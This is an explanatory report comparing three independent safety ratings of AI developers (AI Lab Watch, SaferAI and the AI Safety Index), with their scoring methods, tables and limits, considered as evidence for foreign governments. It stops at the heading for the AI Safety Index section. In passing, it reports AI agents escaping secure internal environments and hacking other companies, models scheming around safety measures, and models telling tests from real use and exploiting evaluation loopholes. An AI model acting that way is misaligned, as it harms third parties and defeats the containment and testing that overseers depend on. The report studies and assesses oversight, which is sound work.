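# Independent safety ratings of AI developers as evidence for foreign governments

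## What is a safety rating of an AI developer, and what could it tell another government?

A safety rating of an AI developer is a score or grade that an outside body publishes for how well the company manages the risks of its AI. The best known come from three sources. AI Lab Watch is a scorecard website that Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, built and ran on his own. SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, scores AI companies' written safety policies. The AI Safety Index is a set of letter grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. All three are private projects that companies can legally ignore.

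The ratings cover frontier developers, which are companies that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine, of which five are American-owned (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three are Chinese (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and one is French (Mistral). The boundary is loose. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies in April 2026, but the institute kept it in for one more edition because of its continued investment in advanced research.

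*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the study behind SaferAI's scores, lists its intended readers as regulators, investors, businesses that build on the models, and civil society groups. It does not list foreign governments, which may have more use for a rating than any of these groups because they have fewer other ways to learn how a company handles danger.

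### What developers publish

Most of the information used in safety ratings comes from the developers being rated. The most important document is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks.

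The core of a typical framework is a conditional promise. The developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous, promises to test for it, and states which protections must be in place once a model has it. OpenAI's framework, for example, sets one threshold at a model that could meaningfully help a person with only basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat. A model past that threshold needs safeguards before release. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, measures to protect model weights in eleven, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. A promise to stop developing or deploying a model if the developer cannot make the risk acceptable is called a pause commitment.

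Frameworks began as voluntary documents. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, notes that most risk management by AI companies is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started to write parts of it into law. One of these is California, where Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

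A system card, also called a model card, is narrower than a framework, which binds the company for future models. The developer publishes a card with a particular model to report the tests it ran, the model's limits and the safeguards in place at the time. Cards vary in depth, even between models from the same company, which makes them harder to compare.

The Seoul commitments gave safety frameworks international standing. On 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies signed a voluntary pledge to publish such frameworks and to be open about their approach to severe risks. They also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks far enough. The UK government stressed that the signatories included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. The Chinese signatory was Zhipu AI, now Z.ai. Four more companies joined later, and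 MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported a marked increase in Chinese names when the British government updated the list on 7 February 2025. The update came days before the Paris summit, which was the signatories' deadline for publishing their frameworks.

Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had still not published a framework when they wrote: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu from China, along with Inflection AI, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published. A foreign official who relied on the signatures alone would have wrongly assumed that the six signatories had published frameworks.

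### Why a government would look abroad

Accidents with AI can spread beyond the company that causes them. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, August 2026) described how AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. Such an accident could also affect companies in other countries.

The other worry is that a model's weights could be stolen. A criminal group or an intelligence service that copied them could run the model without any company monitoring its use, and could try to remove the safeguards. A state that holds its own developers to strict security is therefore still exposed to weak security at developers elsewhere.

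A government has ways to deal with this at home. The Future of Life Institute recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its public release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December the SI Force, a White House body, gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. But the US and China cannot send auditors into each other's developers, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Controlling access to a large market gives a government some influence over foreign companies. Those that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, for example, must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, wherever they have their headquarters. But the Office gets only documents, and only from companies that choose to sign. For anything else,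 a foreign government has to rely on its own intelligence services, what the company publishes, and how third parties assess it.

### What a rating might show

A rating could be evidence of what a company says it will do, what it does, or how its models behave. A company could do well on one of these and poorly on another.

A company's safety framework is evidence of what it has promised to do. SaferAI rates companies only on their frameworks, so its scores measure the strength of those written promises. A company's conduct can be worse or better than it promised. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A secretive company may take more care than it writes down. Stelling and colleagues concede both possibilities and add that outsiders cannot tell which applies without independent audits.

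Conduct is harder to observe. It includes whether a company tested a model before release, whether it let outside experts try to break the model, and what it did after something went wrong. Journalists and whistleblowers reveal some of this, but most of it reaches the public through the company's own reports. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are true. That is a serious limit for a foreign government, which would want someone to check those reports.

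Model behaviour is the one thing an outsider can examine without the company's help, since anyone with access to a model can test it. Two examples appeared in the first days of December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests, including when users try common tricks to get around refusals, while still answering harmless ones. This Artificial Analysis Safety Index is easily confused with the AI Safety Index, but it scores models and does not assess how a company is run. A day later, Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported on a tracker of how models behave when they act as autonomous agents. The models differed widely, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did worst.

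A government could run tests like these itself, but it would see only the models a company has released, and the agents that broke out of OpenAI and Anthropic were running inside the companies. A good test result is also weaker evidence than it used to be. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

The AI Safety Index mixes all three kinds of evidence. It grades companies in six domains, each made up of indicators (the individual items a rating assesses), and averages the domains into an overall grade. One domain covers the text of safety frameworks, another covers the risk assessments a company has carried out, and a third, Current Harms, relies heavily on benchmarks, which are standard tests of model behaviour. In the summer of 2026, Meta scored higher than Alibaba Cloud on risk assessment (D+ against F) but lower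 on current harms (D- against C-), so which company looks safer depends on the domain, and the overall grade doesn't show this.

### Competence and intent

Safety competence is a developer's ability to keep its systems from causing serious harm, as distinct from its stated intentions. A company can sincerely promise to stop at a dangerous threshold but lack the skill to notice that it has crossed one. Noticing depends on elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do before concluding that it cannot do something. In METR's comparison, the frameworks of Magic and NVIDIA contain conditions for halting development but no commitment to this kind of elicitation. Either company may well do the work anyway, but a framework can include a commitment to pause without the elicitation needed to know when to pause.

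A developer's intentions also change faster than its capabilities. The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. A company can revise a policy quickly, but a security team that can keep out a foreign intelligence service takes years to build and is unlikely to be lost suddenly.

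A government worried about accidents or theft abroad is worried about developers' competence. If it fears instead that a rival state will use a developer's models against it, it is worried about intent, mostly the state's, which no rating of a company measures. The closest measure is an indicator on military use that the AI Safety Index added in 2026. That indicator counts toward the same domain grade as watermarking and user privacy, so readers cannot tell from the grade how a developer did on military use.

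### Signals

A signal is an observable fact from which an outsider infers something they cannot see directly. A used-car seller's claim that the engine is sound is a weak signal, because the owner of a bad car can say the same thing for free. A two-year warranty is a costly signal. It is more expensive to offer on a car that is about to break down, so the buyer can learn something from the offer. The seller might also let the buyer's own mechanic inspect the engine. States do something similar when they reduce mistrust through confidence-building measures, such as sharing information or allowing observation.

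Developers' published safety frameworks are closer to promises than to guarantees backed by money. California's fines make breaking those promises slightly more expensive, though $1 million is a small sum for companies of this size. A rating adds a reviewer who checks every developer's published material against the same list of criteria and, in the case of the AI Safety Index, sends the developers a questionnaire. This is useful, but it falls well short of an independent inspection of the AI systems themselves.

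### The three ratings side by side

Stein-Perlman (2025) listed actions that AI companies could take to improve safety and gave each company a percentage for how far it had taken them. His scorecard, AI Lab Watch, covered seven companies, including DeepSeek. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute dates its last update to 15 September, so the ratings are more than a year old.

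SaferAI is still active and last updated its ratings in July 2026. It scores frameworks on 65 indicators, which it calls criteria. A score of 0% means that the framework does not mention a practice, and 100% means that the company handles it in an exemplary way, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The 2025 study covered the twelve developers with published frameworks, none of which were Chinese.

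The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index twice a year. A panel of seven experts grades the companies on public evidence and on answers to a survey, which five of the nine companies returned for the latest edition. That edition, the fourth, came out in July 2026 and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. No newer one had appeared by the start of December, but a fifth may be close, since the previous winter edition came out in December 2025.

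| | AI Lab Watch | SaferAI ratings | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Zach Stein-Perlman, alone | SaferAI, a nonprofit in France | Future of Life Institute, with a panel of seven outside experts |
| Evidence | Public information on what companies do | Published safety frameworks only | Public documents, benchmark results, news reports and a company survey |
| Scale | 0–100% | 0–100% | Letter grades, A+ to F |
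| Chinese developers | DeepSeek | None in the 2025 study | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai |
| Latest edition | Last updated 15 September 2025; no longer maintained | Updated July 2026 | Summer 2026, published July 2026 |

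## How did AI Lab Watch score companies?

Before he built AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman took part in a larger attempt to score AI companies. On 27 October 2023, shortly before the first AI Safety Summit, the British government published 42 practices it thought frontier developers should follow. At its request, six companies published their safety policies the same day. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and seven co-authors, including Stein-Perlman, then compared the policies with the government's list.

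Fifteen people did the scoring. A company got two points for each practice it met, one for each it might have met and none for each it failed to meet, so a perfect score was 84. At least two people checked each score. Anthropic came first with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75% each, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%. The group published its spreadsheet so readers could enter their own scores and see how the totals changed.

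These percentages measured how well a company's document answered the government's list. Amazon lost points partly because its response was short and didn't mention model cards. Anthropic lost most of its points on training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about data from users. A company could therefore lose as much for misreading a question as for lacking a safeguard. Meta's losses had more to do with its business. It was a leading advocate of releasing weights openly, and it did worst on securing model weights and on monitoring misuse. All six companies met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", which suggested to the reviewers that the government had worded it too vaguely.

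### From a single review to a standing scorecard

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch the year after the 2023 review, which had covered a single point in time, and he intended to keep it up to date. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), he described the project as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". He replaced the government's list of practices with his own list of actions. He also looked for evidence in anything a company had made public, while the 2023 group had looked at only one set of policies.

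He had originally hoped the site would attract wide attention, but he no longer expected that by the time it went online. He launched it largely to learn from readers whether the project was worth continuing. He also asked for help finding an institution to house it.

In 2025 he discarded the old content and started again, announcing the result in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025). Lightcone, the organisation behind the web forum LessWrong, designed the new site. Readers could click on any company, category or cell to see the underlying evidence.

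### The seven categories

Stein-Perlman wrote on the site that he worried about future AI causing an existential catastrophe, so all seven of his categories concern extreme risks. Companies earned no credit for protecting users' privacy or for keeping their chatbots from giving bad medical advice.

Risk assessment had the largest weight (27%). Companies earned credit for testing whether their models had dangerous capabilities, including with uplift experiments, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. They were also supposed to prepare ways of checking whether a model would behave well when the stakes were high.

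The next category, scheming risk prevention, made up 21% of the score. A model is scheming if it pretends to share its developer's aims while working around safety measures to gain power. If a company could not reliably prevent scheming, Stein-Perlman wanted it to prepare to catch some scheming models and to find ways to safely use models that might be scheming. He was most concerned about models running inside the companies.

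Boosting safety research counted for 14% of the score. This category covered publishing research on extreme risks, giving outside researchers deep access to models, and mentoring them. The AI Safety Index later used his list of companies' research.

Misuse prevention and extreme security counted for 12% each. Misuse prevention required preparing to stop customers from causing catastrophic harm with models accessed through the company's servers. Extreme security required preparing to protect model weights and code from even the world's most capable hacking organisations by the time AI greatly speeds up research. The last two categories were sharing information about incidents, risks and capabilities (8%) and planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and that safety turns out to be hard (6%).

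AI Lab Watch showed these scores on 13 July 2025, about two months before the final update:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
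| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing risk information | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Total** | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

### From cells to a total

Each cell in the table combines several smaller criteria. Stein-Perlman weighted both the criteria and the categories by how much they currently mattered for safety and by how much they revealed about a company. The total is a weighted average of the seven categories. For Anthropic, the sum is:

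(0.27 × 44) + (0.21 × 3) + (0.14 × 68) + (0.12 × 12) + (0.12 × 3) + (0.08 × 35) + (0.06 × 14) = 27.5

The site showed this as 27% because the exact figure was just under 27.5. Risk assessment and safety research supplied 21.4 of those points. Scheming and extreme security together made up a third of the weight but added only one point, and no other company did much better on them. Most of the difference between companies therefore came from testing and published research, which are the easiest for outsiders to see.

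DeepSeek scored 1% overall, with zero in five categories. Its 8% for research contributed 1.1 points to the total, and its 2% for scheming, which four other companies also received, contributed 0.4. (These add up to 1.5, presumably because the site calculated the total from unrounded figures.) Because Stein-Perlman relied on public information, DeepSeek's zero for security may mean only that the company never described its security.

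Weighting all seven categories equally would leave the ranking largely unchanged. Anthropic would still lead with 26%, followed by Google DeepMind with 20% and OpenAI with 15%. Meta and xAI would tie at 4%, and Microsoft and DeepSeek would remain at the bottom. Google DeepMind would also stay far ahead of Meta, although not every rating ranks it higher.

The individual scores are a bigger source of doubt. When the first version came out in 2024, some readers thought its security scores were backwards, because Google had much more experience of protecting valuable data than Anthropic or OpenAI. Stein-Perlman also had the impression that Google's security was better, but said he had trouble finding objective criteria, based on public information, that would capture this. In the 2025 version, Google DeepMind scored 5% on extreme security and Anthropic 3%. A government worried about the theft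 of model weights could not learn much from a two-point difference when security had been so hard to measure.

### The argument over the numbers

When Stein-Perlman announced the new scorecard, he wrote that he did not "feel great" about its numbers and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. A reader asked why, then, the page had so many of them. *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* records his reply that he thought the numbers were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot of real information, and that he knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value.

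One of the site's designers defended the scores on practical grounds. He said that without numbers, visitors would face a huge amount of prose, and that the table helped them find the interesting parts, usually where companies differed most or where a score was unusually high or low. One reader liked the breakdown by company but wanted the percentages removed because he thought it was silly to base a score on guesswork. He asked what 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean.

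Under this method, a score of 100% would mean full credit on every criterion that Stein-Perlman chose. He said the criteria were not exhaustive, so a company with that score could still have left something important undone. Anthropic's 27% is neither the probability that the company is safe nor the share of the danger it had dealt with. The score is easier to defend as a comparison with OpenAI's 17%, though the gap still depends on which criteria one person chose.

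On the site, he wrote that he endorsed the words more than the numbers and called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls". Foreign officials would probably do best to rely more on the words too, because they can check a written statement that a company has not explained how it will protect its model weights, but not whether 3% is the right score for it.

### AI Safety Claims

Giving a company credit for testing its models doesn't show whether the tests were good. In 2025 Stein-Perlman started a second site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, to examine their quality. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), he wrote that he knew of almost no other analysis of the companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. Reletter's listing of his newsletter, *AI Lab Watch*, quotes him calling the site mostly a reference work for AI safety professionals.

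He criticized OpenAI for not explaining how its test results supported its conclusion that its models could not meaningfully help novices create biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests it reported, and the company did not explain what result would have changed its conclusion. Similarly, Google DeepMind did not say what score on its hacking tests would count as dangerous.

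The problem with Anthropic's and Meta's tests was elicitation, meaning how well the tester draws out a model's abilities. Anthropic ran part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 24% while the previous model scored 21%. METR had earlier got 51% from that previous model, so the choice of tester seemed to affect the score ten times as much as the choice of model. Anthropic said that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable because of differences in infrastructure, and Stein-Perlman admitted that he had not looked into how METR reported its results. The problem was clearer at Meta. Its models did badly on its own hacking tests, and it concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt cybersecurity. When other researchers let the models reason step by step and use tools, the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%.

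Stein-Perlman said he had cherry-picked these examples, so they don't show how good the companies' tests were on average, but they are direct evidence about safety competence.

Stein-Perlman reported in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) that by August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had started saying that their strongest models might help extremists make biological weapons, but that safeguards would prevent this. He added a small scorecard covering the four companies' safeguards against misuse, their security, and their plans for misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend.

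He thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence for their misuse safeguards, while Google DeepMind had said almost nothing about its own. He found xAI's claims about its security very implausible. He also noticed that Anthropic's security standard did not cover insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic had added this exclusion just before it had to meet the standard. A percentage score for security would have hidden this detail. However, he warned in the same post that parts of the new site, one of two he maintained alone, did not yet reflect GPT-5 or recent news about xAI.

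### Why the scores stop in September 2025

Stein-Perlman gave no reason for stopping in the short closing notice he posted on AI Lab Watch. He wrote that he might return to the site or hand it to someone else. His newsletter ended the same month with *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a post on how companies lobby over AI regulation. A year later, his forum profile described his work as research for longtermist philanthropy (giving aimed at improving the far future) and listed AI Lab Watch as past work. Nobody appears to have taken over the site.

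One of Stein-Perlman's late finds gives an idea of what was lost with AI Lab Watch. xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and soon afterwards violated it by releasing a model called Grok Code Fast 1. Stein-Perlman pointed this out, and The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that nobody had covered the violation before. He caught it because he routinely read companies' safety documents closely and compared them with what the companies did. A rating published twice a year can still record such a breach, but perhaps months after the model's release.

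Because he worked alone and without funding, he had no donors to please and could change a score as soon as a company published something new. But unlike the 2023 group, he had no colleagues to score the companies separately, and no organisation had a duty to continue the scorecard when he moved on. Old versions are still online. One copy shows the July 2025 table without the closing notice, and it gives the day and month when the scores were current but not the year. An official could easily take the table for a recent one.

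Even readers who know a score's date can't use the scores to follow a developer over time. Stein-Perlman rewrote the criteria in 2025, so a company's total could differ from its 2024 total even if the company had changed nothing. The new series lasted only a few months, which is too short to show whether DeepSeek or any other developer was getting better at safety.

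## How does SaferAI score a company's safety framework?

SaferAI assesses only safety frameworks, so it covers much less than AI Lab Watch did, but it explains each score in more detail. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, giving 780 scores in total. For each score, they quote the passage they relied on, give their reasoning and suggest how the company could improve, so an official who doubts a score can check it against the passage.

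The criteria come from a model of good risk management that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and several colleagues published in 2025, so SaferAI wrote the standard as well as the scores. Campos and his colleagues adapted much of the model from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, because they thought people might expect similar assurance from AI companies.

### The four dimensions

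SaferAI sorts the criteria into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total.

Risk identification covers how a company decides which dangers to look for. The company earns credit for including the main risks in the research literature, justifying any it leaves out, and having a way to discover risks nobody has listed yet. It should also publish risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a model's abilities could lead to harm.

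Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much danger the company will accept. Ideally, the company would state this as a number, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. It would then set pairs of thresholds, each with a danger threshold, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, and a protection threshold, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around the model's safeguards. If a model crosses the danger threshold, the company has to meet the protection threshold or stop.

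Under risk treatment, SaferAI looks at a company's security for model weights, its safeguards against misuse, and its evidence that a model will not cause harm on its own. The company should also keep checking that these protections work. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the process.

The four dimensions have equal weight but different numbers of criteria: 9 for risk identification, 15 for analysis, 21 for treatment and 20 for governance. On average, a criterion in risk identification therefore counts more than twice as much as one in risk treatment.

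### From wording to marks

Each criterion gets one of seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 10% for a bare mention, 25% for limited information, 50% for adequate information with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail and 90% for comprehensive information. The steps are smaller at the ends because SaferAI thinks the difference between nothing and almost nothing is easier to judge than differences in the middle. Only one of the 780 scores is 100%, which Anthropic got for stating how often it will test its models, in terms of both calendar time and growth in computing power.

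SaferAI gives a company lower marks for writing that it "may" do something than for writing that it "will". In February 2025, xAI mostly used "would" in its framework and promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. In August it switched to "may" throughout and dropped the promise. xAI's mark for using external auditors fell from 50% in the July 2025 scores to 10% in the revised paper. Its marks also fell from 75% to 50% for handling incidents and from 50% to 25% for sharing information with governments and other companies.

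This rule is hard to apply evenly on such a coarse scale. OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" at its highest danger level, but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. Both got 50% for their pause commitments, so the score does not distinguish OpenAI's firm but incomplete promise from xAI's hedged one.

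For some criteria, SaferAI accepts outside checks as an alternative to a company's own work. On security, a precise description of the measures normally counts for 60% of the score, and proof that they are sufficient counts for 40%. Amazon got 90% and 50%, for a combined score of 74%. If it had scored higher than 74% for independent verification of its security, SaferAI would have used that score instead.

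One researcher scored every company on the first three dimensions, and a second scored governance. Two others checked the scores for consistency, and the group discussed them until little disagreement remained. This guards against one person's quirks better than AI Lab Watch's process did, though all the scorers belonged to the same project. A strict scorer would have lowered every company's scores on a dimension similarly, so comparing two companies' governance scores is safer than comparing one company's governance and risk analysis scores.

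### Working out one score

The Future of Life Institute published SaferAI's scores and weights for five companies in July 2025. Anthropic got these marks for decision-making, one of the six parts of governance:

| Criterion | Weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is responsible for each key risk | 25% | 25% |
| Managers have a risk committee that meets regularly | 25% | 0% |
| The company has rules for go/no-go decisions | 25% | 75% |
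| The company has procedures for escalating incidents | 25% | 75% |

The average is (25 + 0 + 75 + 75) ÷ 4 = 43.75, or 44%.

Decision-making makes up 25% of the governance score. Advice and challenge, audit, and oversight each make up 20%, culture 10% and transparency 5%. Anthropic's governance score was therefore:

(0.25 × 44) + (0.20 × 35) + (0.20 × 50) + (0.20 × 50) + (0.10 × 63) + (0.05 × 72) = 47.9, or 48%

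Governance is a quarter of the total, so this contributed 12 points to Anthropic's overall score. A single criterion matters much less. If Anthropic had put someone in charge of every key risk and raised its first mark from 25% to 75%, its overall score would have gone up by only 0.8 points.

In the revised paper, Anthropic's marks for decision-making are 50, 0, 75 and 50%. One mark rose by a step and another fell by a step, so the average is still 44%. Five of its twenty governance marks changed, but its governance score rose by only one point, to 49%. Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during the analysis, so the scorers probably changed their minds about the same text. The averages seem fairly stable, but a single mark could easily be a step too high or too low.

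### The results

The paper as revised in 2026 gives these scores:

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | **Total** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | **34%** |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | **33%** |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | **24%** |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | **21%** |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | **20%** |
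| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | **18%** |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | **18%** |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | **16%** |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | **16%** |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | **11%** |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | **10%** |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | **8%** |
| *Best mark on every criterion* | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | **54%** |

The median score is 18%. No Chinese company appears in the table because none had a framework to score. The paper's sources were last checked several months before SaferAI's July 2026 update, so the table may not show where companies stand now.

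The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too small to rank them. If SaferAI had marked Anthropic one step lower on its pause commitment and on oversight from outside its board, OpenAI would have come first. It would take many more such changes for another company to catch up with either of them.

G42, an Emirati company, came third with a framework that SaferAI had helped it write. It scored 90% both for its risk committee and for promising yearly external audits. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading companies could learn from the others. They also suggest that companies with weaker models may make more ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. If so, a strong framework from a less advanced company may be weaker evidence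 for a government than the same text from a leading developer.

SaferAI's two security marks rank companies differently, which makes them hard to use for a government worried about theft. The first mark covers the security measures a company describes. Amazon has the highest, 74%, having filled nearly three pages with details such as the encryption standards it uses. Anthropic and OpenAI have 40%, Google DeepMind 25%, and xAI and Naver zero. The second mark covers how clearly a company states the level of security it needs for each level of danger. Google DeepMind leads with 63%, while Anthropic has 30% and OpenAI 5%.

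Some gaps are common to the whole industry. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for unknown risks, and the other three scored 10% or less. xAI wrote that it was trying to prevent events causing more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither stated what probability of such an event it would accept. All twelve companies also scored zero on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. That promise would be especially useful to a foreign government, which might otherwise read an outside evaluation that the company had edited.

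### How high could a company score?

SaferAI estimates what is already possible by taking the best mark that any company got on each criterion and combining these marks using the normal weights. The result is 54%, three times the median. A company could reach it by copying the strongest commitment on every criterion from its competitors.

The abstract and executive summary of the same paper give 51% instead. The difference comes from risk analysis, where the summary uses OpenAI's score of 28%, the highest of any company. Taking the best mark on each criterion gives 39% for risk analysis and 54% overall. An earlier version of the paper gave 52%, a median of 18.5%, and slightly different scores for several companies (35% for Anthropic, 25% for G42 and 22% for Meta). None of these changes affects the order of the leading companies, but anyone quoting a figure should say which version it comes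 from.

The highest combined score is 75% for governance but 39% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues plausibly suggest that AI companies can copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had, whereas measuring the risk from an advanced AI model may require methods that nobody has developed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) used a workshop of 22 experts to set out open questions about modelling such risks rigorously, and two members of the ratings team contributed to it. A company that scores badly on governance has therefore probably neglected something it could do now, while a poor score on risk analysis is harder to blame on the company alone.

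### Why the 2024 and 2025 ratings don't line up

SaferAI's first ratings, published in October 2024, used a scale from 0 to 5. SaferAI explained in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that it used "strong" only for grades above 4. Chow (2024) reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that Anthropic came first of six companies with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", Meta and Mistral were rated "very weak", and xAI got zero because it had published almost nothing about risk management.

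Anthropic revised its framework that same October, and SaferAI lowered the company's grade. SaferAI objected that Anthropic had replaced precisely defined thresholds and safeguards with more qualitative descriptions, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company had crossed a threshold or kept a promise. The lower grade doesn't show whether Anthropic had become less careful in practice.

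Anthropic's earlier score of 2.2 out of 5 is equivalent to 44%, and its July 2025 score was 35%, but the two aren't directly comparable because SaferAI changed which documents it assessed. In 2024 it used all of a company's public documents, including model cards and research papers. In 2025 it used only safety frameworks, partly because large companies publish more and might have gained an unfair advantage. It also wanted to reward lasting commitments over things a company had done once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic researchers described letting testers search freely for harmful behaviour, but Anthropic now gets zero for looking for unknown risks because its framework doesn't commit to such testing.

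The change may also have helped Meta overtake Google DeepMind. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind's score had been twice Meta's in 2024. Meta published its framework in February 2025, so SaferAI had a new document to score for Meta just as it stopped counting Google DeepMind's other publications. Google DeepMind objected that SaferAI had not taken all of its safety efforts into account. Nobody can tell how much of the reversal came from Meta's improvement without scores for both years under the same rules.

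SaferAI intended to keep its method fixed after that so that readers could follow each company over time, but it has not fully done so. The July 2025 scores that the Future of Life Institute published used five criteria for the search for unknown risks, while the paper uses two. Meta's score for risk identification fell from 33% in the July scores to 23% in the revised paper, mainly because SaferAI gave Meta's risk models less credit. xAI's score rose from 5% to 22%, although a new framework may explain some of that change.

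### What SaferAI cannot see

SaferAI admits that a change in a company's wording may not reflect a change in its practice. Google DeepMind's older framework named three internal councils, and SaferAI gave it 90% for having a committee that advises management on risk. The next version referred only to an "appropriate governance function", and SaferAI lowered the score to 10%. The councils may have continued to meet as before. Outsiders find it harder to hold an unnamed body responsible, so the new wording reduces transparency, but it doesn't necessarily reduce safety.

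SaferAI judges whether a company makes a commitment and how fully the company describes it, not whether the commitment would work. Amazon's 74% for security shows that it described its security measures in detail, but a foreign intelligence service might still be able to break in. The official descriptions of the marks blur this distinction, because they define 75% partly by whether "implementation appears thorough", which nobody can establish from a policy document.

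The weights add another difficulty, because pause commitments count for only 3.25% of the total. Anthropic's mark of 50% on that criterion therefore added just 1.6 points to its score. If it lost all 1.6 points for having since dropped its unilateral pledge to pause, and nothing else changed, it would still have about 33%. A reader would learn almost nothing from such a small drop about whether Anthropic would stop at a dangerous threshold, and would need to look at the mark for that criterion and the passage it is based on.

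Some companies with small safety teams scored higher than companies with larger ones, which might suggest that the ratings reward good writing more than good safety work. Stelling and colleagues conjecture in reply that a safety team too weak to influence its company's public promises may also be too weak to influence decisions about risk. It is also possible that a large team avoids public promises because lawyers fear being held to them.

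The researchers also accept that scoring frameworks could encourage safetywashing, in which a company makes itself look safer than it is. Their suggestions for improvement can help a careful company fix problems, but a less careful company could use them just to add sentences to its framework, and its SaferAI score would rise either way.

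## How does the AI Safety Index arrive at its grades?

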